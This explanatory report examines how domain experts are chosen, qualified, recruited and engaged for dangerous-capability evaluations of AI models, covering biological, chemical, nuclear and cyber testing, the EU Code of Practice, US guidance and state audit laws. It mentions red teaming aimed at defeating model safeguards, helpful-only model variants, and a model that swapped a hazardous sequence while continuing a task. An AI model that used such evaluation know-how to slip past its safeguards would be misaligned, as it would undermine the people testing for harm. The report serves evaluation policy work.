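# How domain experts are chosen for and used in AI model evaluations

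## Why do AI evaluations need domain experts?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside organisations also run them. Machine-learning engineers know how to run the model and count its answers, but they often need knowledge from other fields to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, whether a trained chemist would already know the answer, or whether a piece of attack code does anything significant. They therefore turn to domain experts, who have specialist knowledge of the field in which a model might do harm. Typical examples are virologists, synthetic chemists and penetration testers (who break into computer systems with the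 owner's permission to find weak points).

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of who might misuse the model, for what purpose, with what resources and through which steps. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the large developers that belong to this industry body usually pick broad areas of risk, then work with domain experts to write scenarios of how the harm could occur. They base these scenarios on historical cases and on what they expect the model to be able to do.

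Evaluators then choose a test. The least demanding one uses automated question sets to compare the new model with an older one they already consider safe, and takes a few days. If the new model is clearly stronger, they test for "bottlenecks", the skills that experts believe attackers would have to gain before they could cause serious harm. This can take a couple of weeks. The most demanding test simulates a large part of the scenario, for instance by asking novices to attempt a harmless stand-in for the task with and without the model.

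Evaluators have to decide which version of a model to run, and with what tools and settings. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so a low score may mean only that it refused. Evaluators therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, and may add web search or other tools. Small changes in settings can also change the score. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the programme of a group that the security non-profit convenes with Concordia AI, gives the example of setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", and says evaluators do not always report which they used.

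After grading, the evaluators compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer sets in advance. If a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. The result can depend on a judgement about how to count refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the scores for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released in October 2026 to approved organisations only. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, the model scored 78.3% when OpenAI gave no credit for refusals, and 85.0% when it counted every refusal as correct to allow for ability that safety training might hide. The indicative threshold for "High" capability was 80%, so on this test the model exceeded it only when refusals counted as correct.

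The last stage is a decision, such as whether to release the model or continue training it. Developers reach this decision in different ways, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and some may separate the people who run the tests from those who make the final decision. They may have to decide on limited evidence. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), the company had no definitive evidence that this 2025 system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the "High" safeguards anyway because its earlier models had come close to the threshold.

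### Four kinds of test

Developers' reports repeatedly describe four kinds of test: benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies and expert probing. The definitions below of the first three follow the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Expert probing is a looser practice that developers describe under various names.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with standard scoring, so that evaluators can compare models over time. Example: OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent 108 questions, each describing a laboratory protocol with an error in it and asking for the correction.
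- Red teaming is a structured attempt to draw harmful behaviour out of a model or to defeat its safeguards. Example: two virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, spent about ten hours pressing ChatGPT agent with high-risk queries.
- In expert probing, specialists work through realistic tasks with the model and rate in a structured form how much it helped. Example: seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each used a helpful-only ChatGPT agent for three to five hours and then filled in a survey.
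- An uplift study measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance that comes from using the model instead of existing tools such as web search. Example: one group of novices attempts laboratory tasks with a model and the internet, another with the internet alone.

These tests measure different things. Batalis and Venkatram (2024), in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, distinguish whether a model is capable, which can be tested on the model alone, from whether it is useful, which depends on the person using it. For example, a model may be able to produce a correct protocol that a novice never manages to ask for. The NTI group also cautions that none of these tests directly measures biological risk. Inferring risk from a score requires showing that the measured ability would remove a real obstacle for a particular kind of attacker.

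### What experts do at each stage

Domain experts identify the hard steps in the threat model, write questions, provide human baselines, probe the model, grade answers and interpret results.

Evaluators need to identify the hard steps first because everything later depends on them. An engineer working alone will tend to test for whatever sounds dangerous, which is a poor guide in biology. Batalis and Venkatram describe a model that improves the stability of proteins. The physics is the same for a research protein, a medicine and a toxin, so the answer to whether the model "could produce something harmful" is always yes, and asking doesn't help the evaluator. A specialist can identify which steps have stopped people in practice. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, points out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus takes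 more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Experts can still misjudge which steps matter. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test of inventing new biological threats, which many treat as a bottleneck, but still help an attacker in a way nobody tested. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also describes the barriers to biological attacks as hard to identify.

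Experts are also needed to write the questions. An engineer can write plenty of them from textbooks and published papers, but the answers will be easy to find online and may already be in the model's training data. It is harder to write questions about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing the work and rarely write down. OpenAI built a set of these questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Some of the answers are known only to people who have tried the protocol themselves. For GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, OpenAI says it collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict which hypotheses the experiments would support (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

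A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same test as the model, and without one a score is easy to misread. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. Without that baseline, an engineer might take 61% for a mediocre mark. A baseline also depends on which experts are tested and how their results are combined. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, every model it tested alongside ChatGPT agent beat 63%, the 80th percentile of PhD experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Someone who used only one of these baselines could report either that the models were better than most specialists or that they still fell short of them. Time limits, access to reference material and pay can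 also change a baseline.

Experts who probe a model find things that no one thought to put in a question set. OpenAI's seven experts gave ChatGPT agent an average success rate of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, but they also caught incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars. An engineer asking for the same protocols would have seen long, fluent, confident answers and had little chance of noticing which line would ruin the experiment. Non-experts can also underestimate a model. The SecureBio virologists noticed that ChatGPT agent could handle background, experimental design and practical help in a single request, while earlier models had needed the work broken up. No single answer would have shown this change, which the virologists judged a clearer pathway to harm.

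Grading also needs domain experts. Open-ended answers are graded with a rubric, a set of written criteria for awarding points, and a grader who does not know the field will give points to answers that only sound right. OpenAI wrote its rubrics for long-form biology questions with Gryphon Scientific and used another AI model to apply them. It then compared that model's grades with a biosecurity expert's and revised the rubric as needed based on the expert's feedback. It can also take a specialist to tell whether a model has helped or refused. In its tests of an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant, SecureBio found that the model sometimes replaced a hazardous genetic sequence with a harmless one and then continued the task. A grader who does not know biology might record this as a safe response. SecureBio thought the swap could reduce the direct risk, but that the remaining help could still be applied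 to the hazardous sequence.

Evaluations need domain experts to interpret the findings, because this is where an engineer is most likely to reduce them to one average. OpenAI's experts thought ChatGPT agent would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields a good deal, since they already had laboratory experience and judgment, but that an undergraduate would still lack the practical skills. OpenAI's threshold concerned novices, so this distinction mattered directly to its decision. Uplift studies raise a similar difficulty. Batalis and Venkatram cite an earlier study of attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise probably explained more of the variation than access to a model did, which someone would need to know the field to notice.

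### From textbook questions to the laboratory

A model that answers 95 of 100 questions from a microbiology textbook may still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. The questions are clearly worded, each has one right answer, and none involves growing a culture. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tests of general scientific knowledge from tests of the detailed and tacit knowledge that a particular step requires. A microbiologist reading the same result would ask whether the model can use a beginner's vague description of a dead cell culture to work out why it died.

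There is now direct evidence of how much the two abilities can differ. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. One group had the internet. The other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers chose for their strong scores on relevant biology benchmarks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

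So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, and tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Those results are consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the large one that the benchmark scores might have suggested.

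*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found weaker evidence that tacit knowledge was the barrier than many readers had taken from the result. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list, which requires reading sequences but no manual skill, and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 succeeded, which made the manual work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments that included the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted.

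The models had often given wrong advice on a step done entirely on a computer, and they did worse when a novice worded the question badly. Nobody can know how many of the others would have failed later for a different reason. Still, the finding changes what we can infer from the trial about newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. An engineer who had concluded from the first analysis that benchmarks exaggerate because laboratory work is manual would have been too reassured, and discovering this required people who could read a cloning notebook.

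### Laboratory sciences and cybersecurity

Machines can take over more of this work in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, many tests can be graded automatically. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text, and a program can check whether the string is correct. Experts still design the exercises and judge how hard they are. OpenAI had an in-house specialist sort more than 100 such challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. When OpenAI tested models on a simulated company network, it left some necessary milestones out of its analysis because they were hard to check automatically.

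Biology offers no such shortcut for most of what matters. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, but that the equivalent in biology would typically need "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of RAND, an American research institute, adds that no one can test the whole path, since that would mean having someone build a weapon. In synthetic biology, the design and construction of genetic material, software can check whether a set of DNA fragments should fit together, as in the cloning task above, but not whether a beginner will manage to join them. Chemistry has much the same problem, since a synthesis that looks sound on paper may fail in the lab. It also gets less attention. OpenAI prioritised biological tests for ChatGPT agent because it considered biological threats potentially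 more severe, and used the results as an indicator for chemistry as well. When an experiment is too slow or too dangerous to run, evaluators have to rely on specialists' judgment instead.

### The principle as developers first stated it

Developers accepted the need for experts early on. In July 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* listed "Draw on domain expertise" as its first recommendation. The recommendations came from interviews and workshops with safety staff at the member companies. The Forum reasoned that a test based on a mistaken or vague idea of the risk will be less effective than one based on a detailed threat model and knowledge of the field. It therefore advised evaluators to consult specialists on risks outside their own competence, from when they develop a test through to when they improve it. Where scientists disagree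 about the risk, the Forum recommended consulting a range of experts and, ideally, openly discussing choices such as the baseline.

The principle is sound, and the laboratory trial supports it, but as a rule it would be almost impossible to break, because the Forum didn't specify what qualifies someone as an expert, how many experts to consult or how to consult them. A company that phoned one biologist could claim to have followed it. The Forum's longer report of April 2025 covered how assessments run in much more detail, but still treated outside specialists as optional, using the word "may". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published that summer, was more specific about qualifications.

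## Who counts as an expert, and how are experts found?

The EU's Code of Practice lists qualifications for experts, which the Frontier Model Forum's advice did not. Other documents now set criteria, including an Amazon study of weapons planning, draft guidance from the US government and an Illinois law on auditors. They differ over whether a degree, years of work or the ability to do a particular task makes someone an expert. Most of them also don't distinguish between kinds of knowledge within a field, although different parts of a test need different kinds.

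### Qualifications in the EU Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require developers to use evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur. Appendix 3.4 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter lists qualifications that would indicate either kind of expertise:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
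- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a related one

One of these qualifications is enough, and because the list is only indicative, a developer can argue for someone who has none of them. The requirement applies to the team as a whole and sets no minimum number of specialists, so a group of machine-learning engineers could meet it by adding one biologist with a doctorate. The list also includes people who have built a well-known test for the risk, whether or not they have worked in the field. Building such a test is reasonable evidence of technical expertise but weak evidence of domain knowledge, since an engineer can assemble a biology question set from textbooks.

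A bigger weakness is how broadly the Code defines relevance. Qualifications have to be relevant to a "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and the Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single systemic risk. Read literally, the list would let a developer who was short of virologists count someone with a doctorate in nuclear engineering as an expert for a test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Signatories are also asked to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which should rule this out.

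The qualifications apply to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before release. During development, a developer can run lighter tests, such as automated question sets, without a qualified team.

Outside evaluators must meet a higher standard. Under Appendix 3.5, developers must also have independent external evaluators test the model. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and information-security procedures, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. A university virology laboratory would have the domain expertise but probably little experience of testing models, while many AI testing firms would have the testing experience but little domain expertise. Few organisations are likely to have both, as SecureBio does.

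Under the Code, a developer can go without outside evaluators if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also do so if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. After a failed search, the developer must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it can still go ahead.

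While the Code was still in draft, interface, a European technology policy think tank, proposed a similar rule. It wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The rule would allow for how new outside testing was and give new organisations enough certainty to enter the field. Interface also wanted the EU's AI Office to oversee an accreditation scheme, so that someone other than the developer would decide who was qualified.

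Appendix 3.5 contains no such scheme, which gives the developer an incentive to find applicants unqualified. The developer judges their qualifications itself, and it avoids outside scrutiny if none of them qualify. It can more easily report that it found nobody if it interprets "significant domain expertise" strictly. A call of 20 business days is also short for people with the scarcest knowledge. A scientist at a government laboratory, for example, may need an employer's permission or a security review before replying.

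### How binding the Code is

Independent experts prepared the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). In a formal opinion dated 1 August 2025, the Commission confirmed that developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Samwald and colleagues caution that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

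The list of qualifications still has some force for companies that sign the Code, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for them will focus on monitoring whether they adhere to it. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, and companies that have not signed must show compliance in some other way.

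The criteria may also spread if developers copy them from a template. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has released a template for a developer's safety framework into the public domain, with one section on qualified evaluation teams and another on independent external assessors.

### Separating the science from the attack

For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited two kinds of experts to grade plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Non-experts had written the plans, with and without a model. Technical experts were to judge the science, and operational experts were to judge whether an attacker could carry out the rest of the plan without being caught.

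A technical expert had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- a PhD in the relevant field, completed or at an advanced stage, and preferably in a specialism close to the weapon in question
- specific expertise in CBRN weapons
- for radiological and nuclear plans, decades in technical roles at a nuclear reactor

An operational expert could qualify through a completed or advanced PhD on the tactics of terrorists, organised criminals or other violent groups, or through substantial peer-reviewed work on the subject. Significant experience, typically ten years or more, working on terrorism or organised crime in the military, intelligence or law enforcement also counted.

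The separation is useful because someone can know one side well and the other hardly at all. A chemist can judge whether a reaction would work but has little reason to know which purchases would attract police attention. A former intelligence officer may know that but be unable to follow the chemistry. The EU Code's term "domain knowledge" could mean either kind of knowledge. Gupta and colleagues found that the model often affected the two sides of a plan differently, so a team with only one kind of expert could have missed part of the result.

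The criteria are less consistent about how much training an expert needs. Graders rated, among other things, whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The rating scale classed the level of a PhD student or teaching assistant as only "Near Expert". Yet someone in the later stages of a PhD could serve as a technical expert, so some judgments that a model had reached expert level may have come from people the scale would place below that level. This may not have harmed the grading much, because a final-year student can know current laboratory methods better than a professor who stopped doing experiments years ago. But the study used "expert" in two senses, and a reader who sees only the headline result would not know which applied.

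The same paper also defines non-experts, a definition evaluators need when they test whether a model helps beginners. For the chemical plans, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have a degree in it. The biological criteria were similar. For the nuclear plans, participants needed no prior courses and could have taken at most two in nuclear science.

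Someone with a chemistry degree but no doctorate or weapons experience therefore fits neither group. Leaving these people out makes the contrast between novices and experts clearer, but the study then provides little evidence about trained graduates, whom OpenAI's experts expected ChatGPT agent to help a good deal.

### Ability instead of credentials

The US government's draft guidance puts less weight on qualifications. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises developers to choose red team members for their ability to succeed at their assigned task. Relevant factors include domain expertise, independence from the developer, a range of perspectives, and no incentives that conflict with the team's goal.

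Developers should compare the red team's expertise, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. If the team falls short, developers can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by dividing a complex task into smaller pieces. The expertise a team needs therefore depends on the threat model. A competent amateur might be enough to represent a lone criminal, but a team that represents a state would need much more skill.

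The approach works best where candidates can demonstrate the ability. In cybersecurity, an evaluator can give a candidate a practice system and watch them try to break into it. No one can legally demonstrate that they can build a biological weapon, so an evaluator has to infer the ability from related work and goes back to looking at degrees and careers.

The draft is much vaguer about other roles. It advises developers to consult "relevant experts" when they create evaluations, and to consider involving experts when they forecast what a model will be able to do. It doesn't define relevance or suggest how many people to consult. But it recommends documenting each red team's composition and expertise, which would at least let readers judge whether the team suited the task.

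The guidance is voluntary, and the Institute issued it as a draft for a second round of public comment in January 2025. Gupta and colleagues cited this draft in 2026, which suggests no final version had replaced it by then.

### Auditors under state law

Some US states have begun to regulate outside auditors, who check whether a company followed the law and its own safety procedures. Unlike evaluators, who test the model, auditors may never run it.

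On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York had already regulated these companies, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely follow theirs. Neither of the earlier laws requires an independent audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

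Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes an audit requirement on developers of the largest models if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The audit report must list the people who took part.

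The Act does not require auditors to know any chemistry, biology or cybersecurity, even though its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical or biological weapon. Auditors may not need this knowledge for much of their work. They can check that a company ran the tests it promised, and that senior staff saw the results before release, without being able to grade a laboratory protocol.

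The Act requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and an auditor has to check that the developer follows that framework. But the Act sets no qualifications for those third parties. An auditor could confirm that a company had consulted outside biologists and have no legal standard for deciding whether they were qualified.

California has instead regulated the auditors without requiring the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the state's law on registering AI auditors as passed on 9 September 2026. An early version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet minimum standards for any audit carried out under a state law. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the covered audits as those that a state law requires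 an independent third party to perform.

If the final law kept that definition, it would not yet cover safety audits of the most advanced models, because California's law on those models does not require any. Registration is also a modest check, because a general register would show developers who offers AI audits but not which of those auditors could recognise a bad virology test.

### A comparison with bank security

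The banking industry has had longer than the AI industry to decide who may carry out tests that look dangerous. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires major financial institutions to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attacks on the institution's live systems. Under Article 27, testers must have a good reputation and specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must also be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct, and have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

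In 2025, the European Commission adopted technical standards that added minimum levels of experience for external red teams. Each team must have a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. The testers must also provide at least five references from previous assignments.

The DORA minimums count experience of the activity itself and don't require a degree. This is possible because penetration testers can legally do most of what an attacker does, several times a year, and find out each time whether it worked. Prospective clients can also ask previous ones about them. Nobody has a comparable record in biological weapons, so "five years' experience" could only refer to related work such as vaccine research or biodefence. A biology rule that copied the DORA figures would look equally strict but measure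 less relevant experience.

Other parts of the banking rules depend less on the field. They set a minimum team size, set different requirements for leaders and members, and require references that someone can check. All three would make sense for a biology evaluation, but the EU Code's criteria include none of them.

### Three candidates

Applying the criteria to particular people shows what the criteria leave out. The table applies the most natural reading of each set to three hypothetical candidates: a synthetic chemist who has never worked on weapons, a self-taught developer of exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) who has no degree, and a computational biologist who has never worked at a laboratory bench.

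| Candidate | EU Code, evaluation team (Samwald and colleagues) | Technical expert (Gupta and colleagues) | Red-team member (U.S. AI Safety Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic chemist, no weapons background | Qualifies with a PhD or three years' relevant work | Qualifies with a PhD in chemistry | Suitable for tasks about synthesis |
| Self-taught exploit developer, no degree | Qualifies through equivalent experience or three years' relevant work | No cybersecurity criteria | Suitable if able to do the task |
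| Computational biologist, no bench experience | Qualifies with a PhD or publications | Qualifies with a PhD in biology | Suitable for work done on a computer |

A chemist who has spent a career making medicines could tell whether a proposed synthesis would work, which steps often fail, and whether a beginner would notice the failure. Gupta and colleagues gave organic chemistry as an example of a suitable specialism, but technical experts in their study scored every stage of a plan, including how the attacker would release the agent, and estimated the chance of mass casualties. Making medicines gives a chemist little basis for judging release or casualties. A chemist who assumes that synthesis is the hardest part might also rate a plan as more dangerous than it is. It is safest to have the chemist grade only the production steps and someone who has worked on chemical defence grade the rest.

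The exploit developer may be the best qualified of the three for the work but has the most difficulty proving it. The EU Code allows for "equivalent research or engineering experience", so a degree is not required. But a company that expects a regulator to check its records may still prefer someone with a PhD, because a degree is easier to document than equivalent experience. The lack of a degree would not matter under the DORA standards either, but years of writing exploits alone at home might not count as penetration testing experience. A practical trial would establish the developer's skill faster than any of these rules, but it would not show whether the developer understands the systems that an attack would affect. For example, someone who can break into a hospital's network may not know which machines the hospital could manage without for a day.

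Credentials are most misleading for the computational biologist. A doctorate and a list of publications meet the criteria for an expert in both the EU Code and the Amazon study, and neither separately requires laboratory experience. Yet many of the most important questions in a biology evaluation concern tacit knowledge of laboratory work, which this person has had no chance to gain.

In the cloning task from the trial by Hong and colleagues, a computational biologist could probably have spotted the wrongly chosen DNA fragments in the chat transcripts. But it would have taken someone who had joined DNA fragments by hand to work out why some participants failed at that step even with the right ones.

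All three people could be useful, but each could also give confident answers to questions outside their competence. Whether someone is an expert depends on which step of the threat model they are judging. The EU Code permits developers to assign people by step but does not require it. Gupta and colleagues separated science from operations, but could also have separated the scientific steps from each other.

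### How evaluators find experts

Where evaluators look for qualified people affects whom they recruit. They seldom publish who declined to take part, so outsiders mostly have to infer the resulting biases from how each recruitment method works.

A public call reaches people whom the developer does not already know. OpenAI used one in September 2023 to start its Red Teaming Network, inviting specialists from many fields without requiring experience with AI. People who answer such calls probably tend to follow AI already, have spare time, and be comfortable working with an AI company. The call may therefore miss biologists who think the risk is exaggerated, as well as those who think companies should stop building these models. If the call concerns weapons, the developer also has to spend time screening out applicants who want access for the wrong reasons.

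A developer with a standing network can ask its members for help at short notice, which is valuable when a release is only weeks away. Members also learn how to get good answers from models and can compare a new model with earlier ones, as SecureBio's virologists did with ChatGPT agent. However, experienced members become less like the people they are meant to represent, since they may find a model easy to use because they have used many others.

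Many evaluators also recruit through people they know. Gupta and colleagues found their non-expert participants through professors and other specialists, through mailing lists for students and staff, and by approaching people directly on social media. They invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. They then checked by hand that each registrant met the criteria. They found their experts through a similar network.

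Finding experts through professors' recommendations is efficient, since asking a professor is often a better way to identify a capable colleague than using a form. But professors mostly know other academics, who tend to know more about published research than about industrial production. People who recommend each other may also have trained in the same laboratories and share a view of which steps are difficult. If so, agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five experts who have never met.

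Hiring a specialist firm, as OpenAI did with Gryphon Scientific, saves the developer from assessing individual scientists. A firm may already have secure systems and staff who are used to handling sensitive information, and it can put together a team with different skills. But if several developers hire the same few firms, one firm's mistaken belief about the main obstacle to an attack could end up in several companies' tests, and their results would then appear to confirm one another.

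Government laboratories have knowledge that a public call for experts is unlikely to turn up. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft says that agencies can coordinate work on sensitive misuse risks in classified settings. Anthropic, for instance, has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the U.S. nuclear stockpile, to test its models for nuclear risks. The drawback is that the developer may receive a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, and the public may not see the conclusion or the reasoning.

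Government specialists may also be biased, because much of what they know concerns state weapons programmes, which had large budgets and demanding requirements. They might dismiss a crude plan that would never satisfy an army but could still kill people. They might also overestimate what a plan could achieve, if they have only seen well-funded teams and forget how much help those teams had.

### The shortage of weapons knowledge

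Every way of finding experts is limited by how few people know how biological and chemical weapons work in practice. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, so someone who joined at 25 in its final year would now be over 80. International treaties ban both kinds of weapon, and most people with current knowledge gained it through defensive work such as detection, decontamination, treaty inspection or criminal investigation. What they know is often secret. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that developers may lack both the expertise to assess some risks and access to the people who have it.

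The staffing of the Amazon study suggests how thin the supply of experts is. Gupta and colleagues list 12 technical experts each for the chemical and biological plans, 11 each for the radiological and nuclear plans, and 32 operational experts shared across all four fields. These figures add up to 78, but the paper gives a total of 67. The difference of 11 fits their remark that the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people. They attribute this to the overlap between the two fields, and convenience was probably also a reason.

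The shortage also affects what counts as relevant experience. Long service at a nuclear reactor qualified someone as a technical expert on nuclear plans. This was reasonable because the scenario involved acquiring and smuggling nuclear material, and reactor staff know how such material is stored and handled. They would be a poor choice for judging the design of a bomb. A reader told only that "nuclear experts" had graded the plans could not tell whether the graders' experience suited the task.

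Stricter criteria cannot solve this on their own. A developer that insists on direct weapons experience may find nobody, and under the EU Code it could then go ahead without outside evaluators. Accepting any doctorate in a related subject will fill the places, but with people who have to guess about the most important steps.

In such a small field, the same specialists may also describe the threat, help design the test and judge the answers. The experts at Nemesys Insights helped Gupta and colleagues write the study's criteria and co-wrote the paper, and the team chose some of its thresholds after discussions with subject-matter experts. This overlap is hard to avoid, but if the specialists share a mistaken idea of what stops attackers, the mistake will affect the threat model, the test and the grades, and their agreement with each other will not reveal it.

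## On what terms do experts work?

A qualified virologist could test a model as the developer's employee, as a contractor paid for an afternoon, or as part of an outside organisation that chooses its own methods. The arrangement affects which version of the model she can use, how long she has and whether she can publish her findings.

### Forms of engagement

Kumari reported in November 2026 that companies still do much of their safety testing with their own staff (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Employees can test a model while it is still in training and repeat the test each time it changes. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and one company would struggle to hire a leading specialist in every field. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) gives this hiring difficulty as a reason to work with outside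 organisations that already employ such specialists.

Contractors do a defined piece of work, such as writing questions or grading answers, for a fee. Hiring one is the simplest way to get a few hours from a rare specialist. But the developer chooses the work, so a chemist paid to grade 50 answers may be unable to tell whether those answers are typical of the model.

Members of a standing network are contractors whom the developer has already vetted. OpenAI told applicants to its Red Teaming Network that they might work as little as five to ten hours a year. It paid members for the projects they joined and often required them to sign confidentiality agreements.

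A white paper that OpenAI published in November 2024 describes how the company organised external red teaming. OpenAI started with a threat model, which it used to choose the fields to test and the people to invite. It then decided which versions of the AI model the testers would use. An early version without safeguards could reveal the model's capabilities, while a later one could reveal gaps in the safeguards. OpenAI gave the testers instructions and a format for recording their findings, and used the results to build repeatable automated tests. This design is good for discovering new problems but weaker as a check on the company, because OpenAI chose the testers, the subjects and the model versions.

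Outside organisations test models with their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that they examined GPT-5 on subjects including deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity.

The main government teams are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute. Both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent and later found two new security vulnerabilities in it. Both teams rely on developers' willingness to take part, though not on their fees.

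Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices but belong to another organisation. They are meant to combine an employee's view of how the company trains and uses its models with an outsider's freedom to criticise.

### Matching the form to the purpose

The right arrangement depends on why the developer wants outside help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three purposes: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

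Confirmation means checking the developer's own evaluation by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its safety conclusions follow from the results. A biologist might check whether a set of laboratory questions covers the step that stops most attackers. To rerun tests, assessors need a nearly identical model and the original prompts and rubrics. A review of methods depends more on documents and is most useful while the developer can still change the test. OpenAI chose a methods review for its open-weight gpt-oss models because few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat its experiments.

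Outside organisations, government teams and embedded evaluators are suited to confirmation. A contractor could also do it, unless they helped write the test.

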